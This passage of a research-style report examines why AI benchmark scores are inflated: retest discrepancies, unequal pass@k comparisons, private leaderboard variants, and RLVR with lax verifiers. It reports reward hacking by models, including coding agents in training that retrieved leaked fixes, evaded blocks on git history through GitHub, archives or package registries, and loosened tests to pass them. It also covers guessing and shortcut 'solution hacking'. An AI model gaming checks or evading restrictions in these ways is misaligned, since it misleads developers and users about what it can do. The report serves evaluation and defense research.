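| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model) | – | 28.7% | – | 22.3% |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% | 24.7% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% | 24.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% | 30.3% |

Open-RS3's reported score is 18 points above the starting model's retested score, but when Open-RS3 was retested too, its lead was only 1 point. The starting model's score had a standard deviation of 4.8 points from run to run, so a 1-point lead could easily be due to chance. DeepScaleR's reported score was also too high, but on retest it kept an 8-point lead on both years' problems.

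Retests do not always lower scores. Tu and colleagues compared 14 published results with their own and found that eight of the published scores were higher and six were lower. The published scores were 2.2 points higher on average, mostly because of a few models on AIME 2024. On a different mathematics test, one model scored 6.4 points higher when retested, so inconsistent settings can hide gains as well as create them.

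Some gains appeared consistently across repeated runs but not on new questions. The training method LIMR raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 20.7% to 30.7% on AIME 2024, but its AIME 2025 score went from 8.7% to 7.8%. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this pattern to overfitting. Contamination is another possibility, since the same model could recite MATH-500 problems. By contrast, OpenThinker, which was trained on solutions written by a stronger model, scored about 18 points higher than an ordinary Qwen model on AIME 2024 and 19 points higher on AIME 2025.

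### Unequal numbers of attempts

A comparison can also favor the new model by giving it more tries. The measure pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves each problem on 20% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 20%, but its pass@8 is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. If a paper reported pass@1 before training and pass@8 after, it would show a gain of 63 percentage points even if training had changed nothing.

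Tu and colleagues report that papers on RLVR repeatedly give pass@k for the trained model but allow the original model far fewer attempts. They recommend plotting both models' accuracy against the number of attempts, with the same settings. Such curves are also relevant to a separate dispute over whether RLVR teaches models anything new.

Their retests do not show how many points unequal numbers of attempts have added, because the published scores they compare are single-attempt accuracies or averages over many single attempts (avg@k). Averaging makes a score more precise without raising its expected value, whereas pass@k raises it. The gaps in those retests must come mainly from other causes, such as prompts, settings, dataset versions and chance.

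### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of users, who see two anonymous answers to their prompt and pick the better one. It measures preference rather than reasoning, but it provides a well-documented case of developers choosing variants by their results. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the site from January to March 2025, shortly before Meta launched Llama 4. A company could publish its favorite variant's score and withhold the rest. Simon Willison, a software developer, noted on his blog that the Llama 4 variant that did well on the leaderboard was not the model Meta released.

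The critics and the site's operators disagree about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that they had chosen the spread between the simulated variants arbitrarily. It put the real boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that new votes would shrink this to zero. It also rejected the charge of favoritism, saying any company could test as many variants as the site had room for.

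Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error, about 21 points either way, overlapped, so the scores did not indicate a difference in quality. That is correct, and it is why publishing only the higher score would be misleading. If the margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would gain a little over 20 points by luck. More votes would reduce this gain, so Arena's lower figure is plausible for a model with thousands of votes.

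A gain of 50 or 100 points would require variants that really differ in their appeal to voters. Arena sees helping companies find their best models as a benefit of the site. But the variant that voters prefer may not be better at anything else. When Singh and colleagues made Arena data 70% of a model's fine-tuning mix, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not apply to human votes.

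LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 still allows companies to test private variants. If a company has tested more than ten in parallel, LMArena labels the released model's score provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. If the final score also counted votes from before the release, the new votes would only dilute the excess that came from picking a variant with a lucky score. With 2,000 earlier votes, half of that excess would remain.

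### Old rankings on new questions

Image recognition researchers had tuned their models against the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new images for both by repeating the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and most changes in rank were small. On ImageNet, for example, the top model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, though both scored 72.2% on the new images.

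If tuning had caused the drop, later models should have lost more, because they came after more rounds of tuning on the same images. In fact, they lost less. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Across all models, the results fitted a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%.

A slope above 1 means that each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly. The slope is strong evidence that most of the progress was real, though it does not rule out a little overfitting, because a harder test also leaves more room for the scores of top models to differ.

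A recent experiment helps explain why the ranking of models can stay the same even when their scores are inflated. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 small image and text models. For each of 40 combinations of model design and benchmark, they tried 30 configurations at a time and chose the best one using either the test or separate data. Choosing on the test raised the average score by between 0.1 and 2.8 points. When they did this for only one design, 18 of the 40 changed rank, but when they did it for all of them, only two pairs of neighbors swapped places and the top design never changed. The configurations were random, however, so the experiment leaves out the repeated adjustments developers make after seeing each result.

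This protection may not extend to language models, because their developers use different data and put different amounts of effort into each test. On GSM1k, the newly written copy of GSM8K, some model families lost several points and others almost none. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, giving leaked items no credit changed the models' ranking.

Two 2026 benchmark papers report that model rankings stayed stable when the questions were resampled. In *FrontierMat* (2026), a test of materials research, GPT-6 Astra came first in 97% of 10,000 resamples. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) found that a random half of its 899 questions largely preserved the order of the top ten models, although gaps below about 2 points were too small to trust. Resampling can show whether a ranking depends on a few questions that happened to favor one model, but it cannot detect tuning or leakage that affects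 the whole test.

*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector work, comes closer to a fresh test because it combines public datasets with internal ones. For question answering, the ranking on public data alone correlated strongly with the full ranking (Spearman's ρ = 0.877, where 1 means the same order), but about 41% of the models moved by five or more places, and the shifts were larger near the top. The internal questions cover different material, so some models may have moved because they were better or worse at it. Because the full ranking includes the public data, the correlation overstates how well public results predict performance on the internal questions alone.

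## Training that rewards answers a flawed checker accepts

When a developer keeps the best-scoring of several models, luck affects which one it releases. Reinforcement learning makes a similar selection among a single model's answers, many thousands of times in one run. If the verifier accepts bad answers, this selection trains the model to give more of them.

### How training strengthens a false positive

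In each step of RLVR, the model writes several answers to a problem, the verifier marks each one 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected), and training makes the model more likely to produce the accepted ones. Because training uses only this mark, it reinforces a false positive, an accepted answer that isn't a real solution, just as much as a real solution.

Suppose a model writes eight answers. Two are real solutions, one is a shortcut that the verifier wrongly accepts, and the verifier rejects the other five. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Under GRPO, which compares each reward with the group's average, all three accepted answers get an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29. If the verifier had rejected the shortcut, the shortcut's advantage would have been −0.58 and each real solution's would have been 1.73. The mistake therefore reinforces the shortcut and reinforces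 the real solutions less.

The effect is greatest on problems that the model can't solve. A strict verifier rejects all eight answers, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. But if a lax verifier accepts one shortcut among the eight, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65, and no correct answer is rewarded alongside it. Training can only reinforce the shortcut if the model happens to produce it first.

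### A general rule or a list of trains

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, labels each train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a general rule that explains the labels. In the smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A correct answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. The shortcut is to answer "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound". A verifier that checks only whether each train gets the right label accepts both answers.

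The researchers tell them apart with isomorphic perturbation testing. They rename the objects, so that train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but leave the colors and directions unchanged. Then they recheck the same answer. The rule still works because t1 has a red car, but the list fails because train0 no longer exists. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut.

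The model doesn't have to solve a new problem, so it can't fail because the new version is harder, as it can in most perturbation tests. The test also catches a list disguised as a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars." It would miss a contrived rule that identifies each eastbound train by its own combination of color and length, because the renaming doesn't change those properties.

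Each model tried each of 1,000 puzzles once. The last column below is the total of real solutions and shortcuts, which is the score the lax verifier would have given.

| Model | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | Score with the lax verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 4 | 82% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 80% | 84 | 88% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 68% | 32 | 71% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 55% | 0 | 55% |
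| GPT-5-nano | 47% | 368 | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 0 | 32% |

The lax verifier inflates GPT-5-nano's score by 37 points. It shows GPT-5-mini gaining 33 points from low to high effort, but only 25 of those come from real rules. It also wrongly ranks GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini at high effort above GPT-5, which found more real rules than either.

Across all models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-nano, a small model, produced about three quarters of them, but the other models also took more shortcuts in the harder levels, about 128 compared with 4 in the easier ones. One would expect this increase if training strengthens shortcuts most where real solutions are rare.

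None of the eight models trained without RLVR used a shortcut. That alone doesn't show that RLVR causes shortcuts, because the models differ in many other ways and Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two open models with RLVR, OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B, didn't use shortcuts either. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training for longer, used 13.

A controlled experiment gives much better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier that determined the rewards. One copy was trained with the lax verifier and the other with a verifier that renamed the objects.

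In the first run, the rewards from the two verifiers rose together until about step 250. After that, the lax verifier's reward kept climbing while the strict one's leveled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. Since only the verifier differed between the runs, the lax one almost certainly caused the shortcuts. But the experiment covered one small model on one family of puzzles, and it doesn't show where GPT-5-mini's shortcuts came from.

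### Coding agents that found the answer during training

The same thing has happened in much larger training runs. During one run at Poolside, a company that builds coding models, its Laguna M.1 model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, rose about 20 points over a weekend. Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the new score of about 64% would have put the model first on the leaderboard, above much larger ones. The team became suspicious because scores on other benchmarks showed no similar jump.

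The copies of the projects used in the test still contained their later history, and the agent had searched it for the real repairs. That leak was presumably there before the weekend too, so the change was in how often the model used it. After the team removed the history, agents looked for the projects on GitHub. When the team blocked GitHub, the agents tried web archives and package registries, not always successfully. Adams and colleagues don't give a score for the model after the fix, so it is unclear how many of the 20 points came from the leak.

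Before training a coding agent on real software repairs, Alibaba's Qwen team removed later code changes and links to GitHub. In the later stages of training, the agent began to reconnect projects to GitHub or download their history, according to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). The team couldn't cut off the network because the agent needed it to install packages and read documentation. Instead, the team blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as *git*, *curl* or *wget*, and told the agent that the action was prohibited.

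The report plots SWE-bench Verified scores during training with and without this blocker. As the agent trained without it became more capable, it learned to retrieve the real fixes with various git commands. The team read through the agent's runs with the blocker on and found that the cheating had effectively stopped. Rogero reproduces the plot as evidence that training reinforces successful cheating. But the gap between the curves doesn't show exactly how much cheating inflated the scores, because the blocker's rule is broad enough to block some legitimate downloads too.

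Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, measured how many of the rewarded attempts in one early run used leaked code. Their CodeWorld tasks ask an agent to add a complete feature to a program. The agent sometimes recovered the finished feature from build folders, installed packages or caches. It did this in 12.33% of all attempts, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward.

These two figures imply that at most 29% of attempts earned any reward, and at most 16% earned one without leaked code. All eight attempts failed on 2,566 of the 3,122 tasks the team screened. Because real solutions were so rare, a fairly uncommon shortcut could account for almost half of the successes that training reinforced. Some agents that used leaked code might have solved the task without it, so 42.84% doesn't measure how much of the model's improvement was false. Zhang and colleagues removed the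 leaks they had identified and protected the test files from tampering.

A flawed verifier can also make a model worse at its task. Maco-RL used a language model to grade office tasks, and the grader was too lenient about badly formed commands. One attempt got full marks even though the system had rejected commands 90 times in 144 turns. Two training steps later, all 256 attempts at these tasks contained rejected commands, 94% of turns were affected, and the reward collapsed. Training became stable only after several repairs, the last of which was to end an attempt with zero reward at the first badly formed command.

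*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a more thorough defense against leaks. Before training, the developers had a separate agent look for ways to cheat, closed the ones it found, and repeated this until it found no more. During training, a grader inspected the agents' work. When it confirmed that an answer came from a leak, it set the reward to zero, and the program recalculated the group's average. In the earlier example with eight answers, this would lower the shortcut's advantage from 1.29 to −0.58.

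Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run. The true rate could be higher, since this counts only the cheating the grader detected. Simple rules can also miss some ways of cheating. In one of MiMo's early cases, an agent installed a newer release of the program it was supposed to repair and read the fix there. The install command contained no repository link, so Qwen's rule would not have blocked it.

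Even with leaked solutions removed, tests can be incomplete and let poor code pass. In runs without the grader, MiMo's developers found more and more code that hid errors or loosened its own checks to pass the tests.

### Shortcuts outside the training tasks

In these cases, models took shortcuts on the same kinds of task they were trained on. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for a broader effect. They call reward hacking "specification gaming". In one of their eight settings, a model must summarize several articles, but one of the files is empty and the scoring program checks only that the answer is in the right format. A model games the test if it invents a summary for the empty file.

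They compared four pairs of open models, each made up of a model and a version given further reasoning training by reinforcement learning. In every pair, the version with further training gamed the tests more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. A 170% increase would raise a rate from 10% to 27%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. The researchers suggest that the rise was larger in coding because much of the training used coding tasks.

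Some of the increase may reflect greater competence, because the earlier models had more trouble with complicated tasks, such as the one with the missing article, and a model can't game a task it can't finish. The paired models differ in more than RLVR; for instance, one was also trained on people's or models' preferences between answers. The comparison is therefore less conclusive than the one with two verifiers, but it covers a much wider range of tasks.

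More reasoning time had a weaker effect than in the train puzzles. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed more often at high effort than at low, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them. Every model also gamed less at high effort in at least one setting.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested whether cheating learned on one programming task spreads to another. Reward hacking on HumanEval, which was not used in training, rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over the full training. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning on example solutions and 17% after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on examples also increased cheating, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause.

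### New abilities or more reliable answers

Researchers also disagree about what RLVR teaches when the verifier is sound. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

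An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves the first problem on 30% of attempts and the second on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 90% and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

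Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, without adding new ways of reasoning. They also found that the original model could solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model could. Their evidence that the original model could have written the trained model's solutions is thin, because they compared the probabilities of answers to only two problems.

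More attempts also give a flawed verifier more chances to make a mistake. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers, a model that never solves a problem still has a 92% chance of passing at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions that the models could solve. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23. Lucky guesses can't explain much of the original model's success on these questions. The trend was similar on programming problems, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely.

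If this view is right, the score on a single attempt is still correct, and a model that solves a problem nine times in ten is more useful than one that solves it three times in ten. But the claim that the higher score shows an ability the original model lacked would be overstated.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256, the estimated chance of solving it within 256 attempts, is already almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries. In their experiment, between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, the average single-attempt score on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from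 75.2% to 70.6%.

During training, the model solved some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the original had solved. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that the original couldn't solve a problem, since a model with a 0.2% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 about 60% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then designed a training method that focuses on problems the model failed in all eight attempts and makes its wrong answers less likely. Pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a gain of three problems, but by no more than 0.4 points on the other three benchmarks. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had also improved with random rewards, so the results may not apply to other models. The gains show that the decline in pass@256 is avoidable, but they are weak evidence of new abilities.

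Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got a larger increase with help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they trained a model on worked solutions to 20 problems that it could rarely or never solve, and then used reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The result for ordinary RLVR supports Yue and colleagues, and the larger gain is consistent with their earlier finding that a model can learn new ways of solving problems from a stronger model's solutions.

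Studies of models' internals have also reached different conclusions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features related to reasoning that were close to zero early in training and clearly positive by the end, and interpreted them as new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed which outputs a model was likely to produce, but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. Both could be right, since the second result concerns only one part of reasoning.

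The two sides may also be separating reliability from ability too sharply. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. Suppose a problem takes 50 independent steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts is about 0.4%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem on about 8% of attempts and is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256. The model can then solve a problem it had almost no chance of solving before, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

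The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes a middle position, describing RLVR as making a model more reliable where it already succeeds and possibly producing new behavior on problems at the edge of its ability. This fits how training works, because RLVR can strengthen solutions that the model finds only occasionally.

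## Correct answers reached by guessing, search or recall

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, measured how often models get the right answers to hard science problems by guessing, search or recall. They use the term "solution hacking" for cases where a model gives the right answer but, at an essential step, uses a shortcut instead of the reasoning the problem is meant to test. They suspect that RLVR encourages this, because guessing and checking sometimes earns a reward and giving up never does, but they haven't tested whether it does.

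### What counts as a hack

Ren and colleagues ask three questions about each solution:

- Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem is meant to test, or only an incidental one?
- Does it bypass the target skill, or exercise that skill in a different way from the reference solution?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a guess fits some of the conditions?

In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed the 81% and stopped, without checking thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%). This counts as a hack. In a similar problem, a model also tried a candidate, iron, but it had first derived an equation from the data and then used it to rule out the alternatives, so its solution counts as clean.

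Numerical search is harder to classify. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied sets of primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the model searched instead of using number theory, and the search showed only that the primes it found multiply to the given number.

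But a match proves the answer here, because every whole number has only one factorization into primes, so no other six primes could work. The paper treats candidate testing as legitimate where it is an accepted method and the check is conclusive, and by that rule the solution is arguably legitimate. The problem's author probably wanted a different method, though. That matters if the score is meant to measure skill at number-theoretic derivations, and much less if it is meant to measure whether the model can solve such problems. The prompt asked for full step-by-step reasoning and did not forbid a search.

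This dispute affects only a small part of the results. Numerical search and enumeration together make up about 11% of the 682 hacks that the paper sorts by type. Nearly three quarters are formulas that the model asserted without deriving, or answers that it guessed or remembered. In one physics problem, a model gave up on deriving the shape of a hanging elastic rope and wrote that it recalled a "known fact" that the shape is a parabola. The sorting is rough, since an earlier version of the judge chose the same type as a human expert less than half the time.

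### How often it happens

Ren and colleagues collected 3,528 solutions from eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) decided by majority vote which solutions were hacks, without seeing the correct answers. If a panel member had written the solution, only the other two voted, and both had to call it a hack. To check the panel, experts with PhDs labeled 300 solutions, one expert per solution, and the panel agreed with them 75% of the time.

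The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very difficult expert questions. Part of this rise occurs because only leading models took the easy problems, while the other two figures include much weaker models. For the strongest model in each family, the rates are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

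These rates also include wrong answers, even though a hack, by definition, reaches a correct answer. The panel flagged 60% of GPT-4.1's solutions, but GPT-4.1 answered 10% of the problems correctly, so most of its shortcuts did not raise its score. Score inflation depends on the share of correct answers that were hacks, which ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

Factors other than difficulty also affect the hack rate. PHYBench, a physics benchmark, is among the hardest in the study but had the lowest hack rate, 16%, compared with 42% for the mathematics questions in HLE. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than the formulas PHYBench requires.

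### Scores and rankings after the correction

Derivation-adjusted accuracy, or DAA, gives credit only for answers that are correct and not hacked. Let Cᵢ be 1 if solution *i* has the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let Hᵢ be 1 if it is a hack. Then

DAA = average of Cᵢ(1 − Hᵢ),

which equals the ordinary accuracy times the share of correct answers that were not hacks. For GPT-5.5, this is 48.1% × (1 − 0.21) = 38.0%.

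| Model | Accuracy | Hacks among correct answers | DAA | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% | 10.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% | 10.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% | 4.4 |

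GPT-5.5 falls from first place to third, behind Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The six weakest models in the study stay in the same order. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-4.1 shrinks from 38.0 points to 32.3, or 85% of its original size.

Shortcuts can inflate scores more even as they become rarer. The panel flagged shortcuts in 35.7% of GPT-5.2's solutions and 22.0% of GPT-5.5's. But about 46% of GPT-5.5's flagged solutions had the right answer, compared with about 10% of GPT-5.2's, so shortcuts added 10.1 points to GPT-5.5's score and only 3.8 to GPT-5.2's. That difference accounts for 6 of the 28 points that GPT-5.5 gained over GPT-5.2.

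The new order at the top is uncertain. Each model has only about 320 solutions, so Kimi K3's 3.7-point lead over GPT-5.5 is about one standard error if the two scores are treated as independent. Gemini's rise from fifth place to second may be partly due to the voting rule. Because Gemini was on the panel, its solutions were flagged only if both of the other judges agreed, while GPT-5.5's needed two votes out of three.

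### Whether the rates are lower bounds

Ren and colleagues describe all their hack rates as lower bounds, because the panel missed more hacks than it wrongly flagged. It found 61% of the hacks that the experts confirmed, and it flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts considered clean. If *t* is the true hack rate, a panel with these error rates would report

0.61t + 0.17(1 − t).

This equals *t* when *t* is about 30%. The panel reports too few hacks when *t* is higher and too many when it is lower. For instance, the panel reported that 21% of GPT-5.5's correct answers were hacks, which is what it would report if the true share were only 9%.

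However, these error rates can't hold everywhere. A panel that wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions would have flagged at least 17% of the solutions to easy problems, but this one flagged 2.2%. The 300 solutions were also an unusual sample, because the researchers deliberately included many that an earlier judge had flagged. The sample therefore had more suspicious-looking clean solutions than normal, which makes 17% too high an estimate, and more easy-to-spot hacks, which makes 61% too high. Both corrections support the claim that the panel under-counts. The easy problems are weaker evidence than they look, though, because a textbook problem usually has a well-known derivation, which a judge is less likely to mistake for guesswork.

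An appendix to the paper uses the earlier judge to adjust for the unusual sample. It takes the share of flagged solutions that the experts confirmed as hacks and the share of unflagged solutions they found to be hacks, then applies these shares to the flagged and unflagged solutions in the full collection. For the three strongest models in the original study, this raises the hack rate from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. Using the paper's overall error rates for each subject in the same formula gives roughly 33%, 22% and 33%, still above the unadjusted rates.

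So the hack rates for hard problems as a whole are probably too low. The correction to a model's score is less certain because it depends on how often the panel misjudges correct answers, and the paper doesn't report those error rates separately. With the error rates from the expert sample, GPT-5.5's DAA would be about 44%. If the panel instead wrongly flags 5% of clean answers and finds half of the hacks, the DAA would be about 31%. The published 38.0% lies between the two, so it is better read as an estimate than as an upper limit.

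### Telling models not to take shortcuts

If models can derive the answers they guess, they should do so when told not to guess. Ren and colleagues tested this on 1,008 solutions from the panel's three models. They compared the standard prompt with four that warned against shortcuts and let the model say it could not solve the problem rigorously.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Flagged as hacks | DAA | Declined to answer |
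|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| List of banned shortcuts | 38.3% | 10.5% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Strictest | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

The strictest prompt told the model to name its method in advance and mark each key step as derived or guessed. With this prompt, accuracy fell by 8.2 points and DAA by only 3.4. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model had little real ability to solve the problems it had hacked, since DAA would otherwise have risen.

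Almost all of the fall in average DAA under the strictest prompt came from Claude Opus 4.7, whose DAA dropped from 41.2% to 33.0% and which declined to answer 23.5% of the time. Under the list of banned shortcuts, its DAA rose to 44.3%. On competition mathematics, one of the other prompts raised the three models' DAA from 51.9% to 56.2%. Models could therefore derive some of the answers they would otherwise have guessed, but a strict enough warning also made them abandon problems they could solve. A model might also follow the instructions by making a guess look like a derivation, and the panel might not notice because the researchers built the prompts and the panel from the same expert labels.

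### Guessing on FrontierMath

A benchmark can also discourage guessing by asking for answers that are hard to guess. The research organization Epoch AI designed FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, to be "guessproof". Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that a model can run Python code while it works and submits its answer as a short program that returns, for example, a whole number or an algebraic expression. A blind guess at a large number almost never succeeds, but a model can calculate a few small cases, guess the general formula and use it to get the large number.

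Epoch AI asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 chains of thought that o3-mini-high, an early OpenAI reasoning model, had written for FrontierMath problems. Thirteen led to the correct answer. In one of them, the model made a correct conjecture and used it to calculate the answer without trying to prove it. Epoch AI calls this "cheesing" and found it in a substantial minority of the correct solutions. Making FrontierMath's answers hard to guess therefore reduced this kind of shortcut but didn't prevent it.

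Guessing can also lower a model's score. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, one problem's author suggests that models fail on it because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. GPT-5.2 Pro had just scored 31% on Tier 4, the hardest set. It solved two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone, who judged the solutions valid but said they used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Like the search for six primes, these solutions are evidence that the model can solve the problems, but not that it has the skill he meant to test.

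That record is unlikely to come from memory of leaked answers. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, but GPT-5.2 Pro solved only 5 of those, compared with 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept private. Models may still benefit from recalling published mathematics. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a Tier 4 problem that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first to solve, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author didn't know about the preprint. Mathematicians routinely build on earlier results, so this is a success at research, but the problem was easier than its author believed.

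### Grading the proof

Mathematical olympiads avoid much of this difficulty by grading the whole argument. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports the Google model's results on a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem that asks how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a large grid with hidden monsters. The answer is 3, although 2,023 looks more natural. Deep Think answered 3 in four of ten attempts, each time with completely incorrect reasoning. The problem was public before the model's training data ended, so the model may have recalled the answer. A test that checked only final answers would have given it 40%, even though it never solved the problem.

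Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, graded eleven models' proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Each model tried the six problems four times, and two experts graded each problem out of 7 points, for a maximum of 42. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored highest, with 12.6 points, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (10.3), o3 (9.1) and o4-mini (8.0). The other seven models scored 2.0 or less. Of the top four, only Gemini was released before the problems were public.

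Models at that time did about as well as top human competitors on AIME, which checks only a number. Some of the errors in their USAMO proofs suggest how they may have reached those numbers. Models often noticed a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held, which can be enough to get the right number but proves nothing. In one problem, QwQ, a model from Alibaba, worked out that every even number satisfied the condition but gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single answer in a box. However, USAMO problems are also harder than AIME problems, so we can't tell from the low marks how many AIME answers were guesses.

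A year later, models had largely closed this gap. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO and GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%. Three language models graded the proofs, then the researchers reviewed every solution by hand. On two problems, the researchers assumed that the three grading models had together found every flaw, so those marks could be slightly too high.

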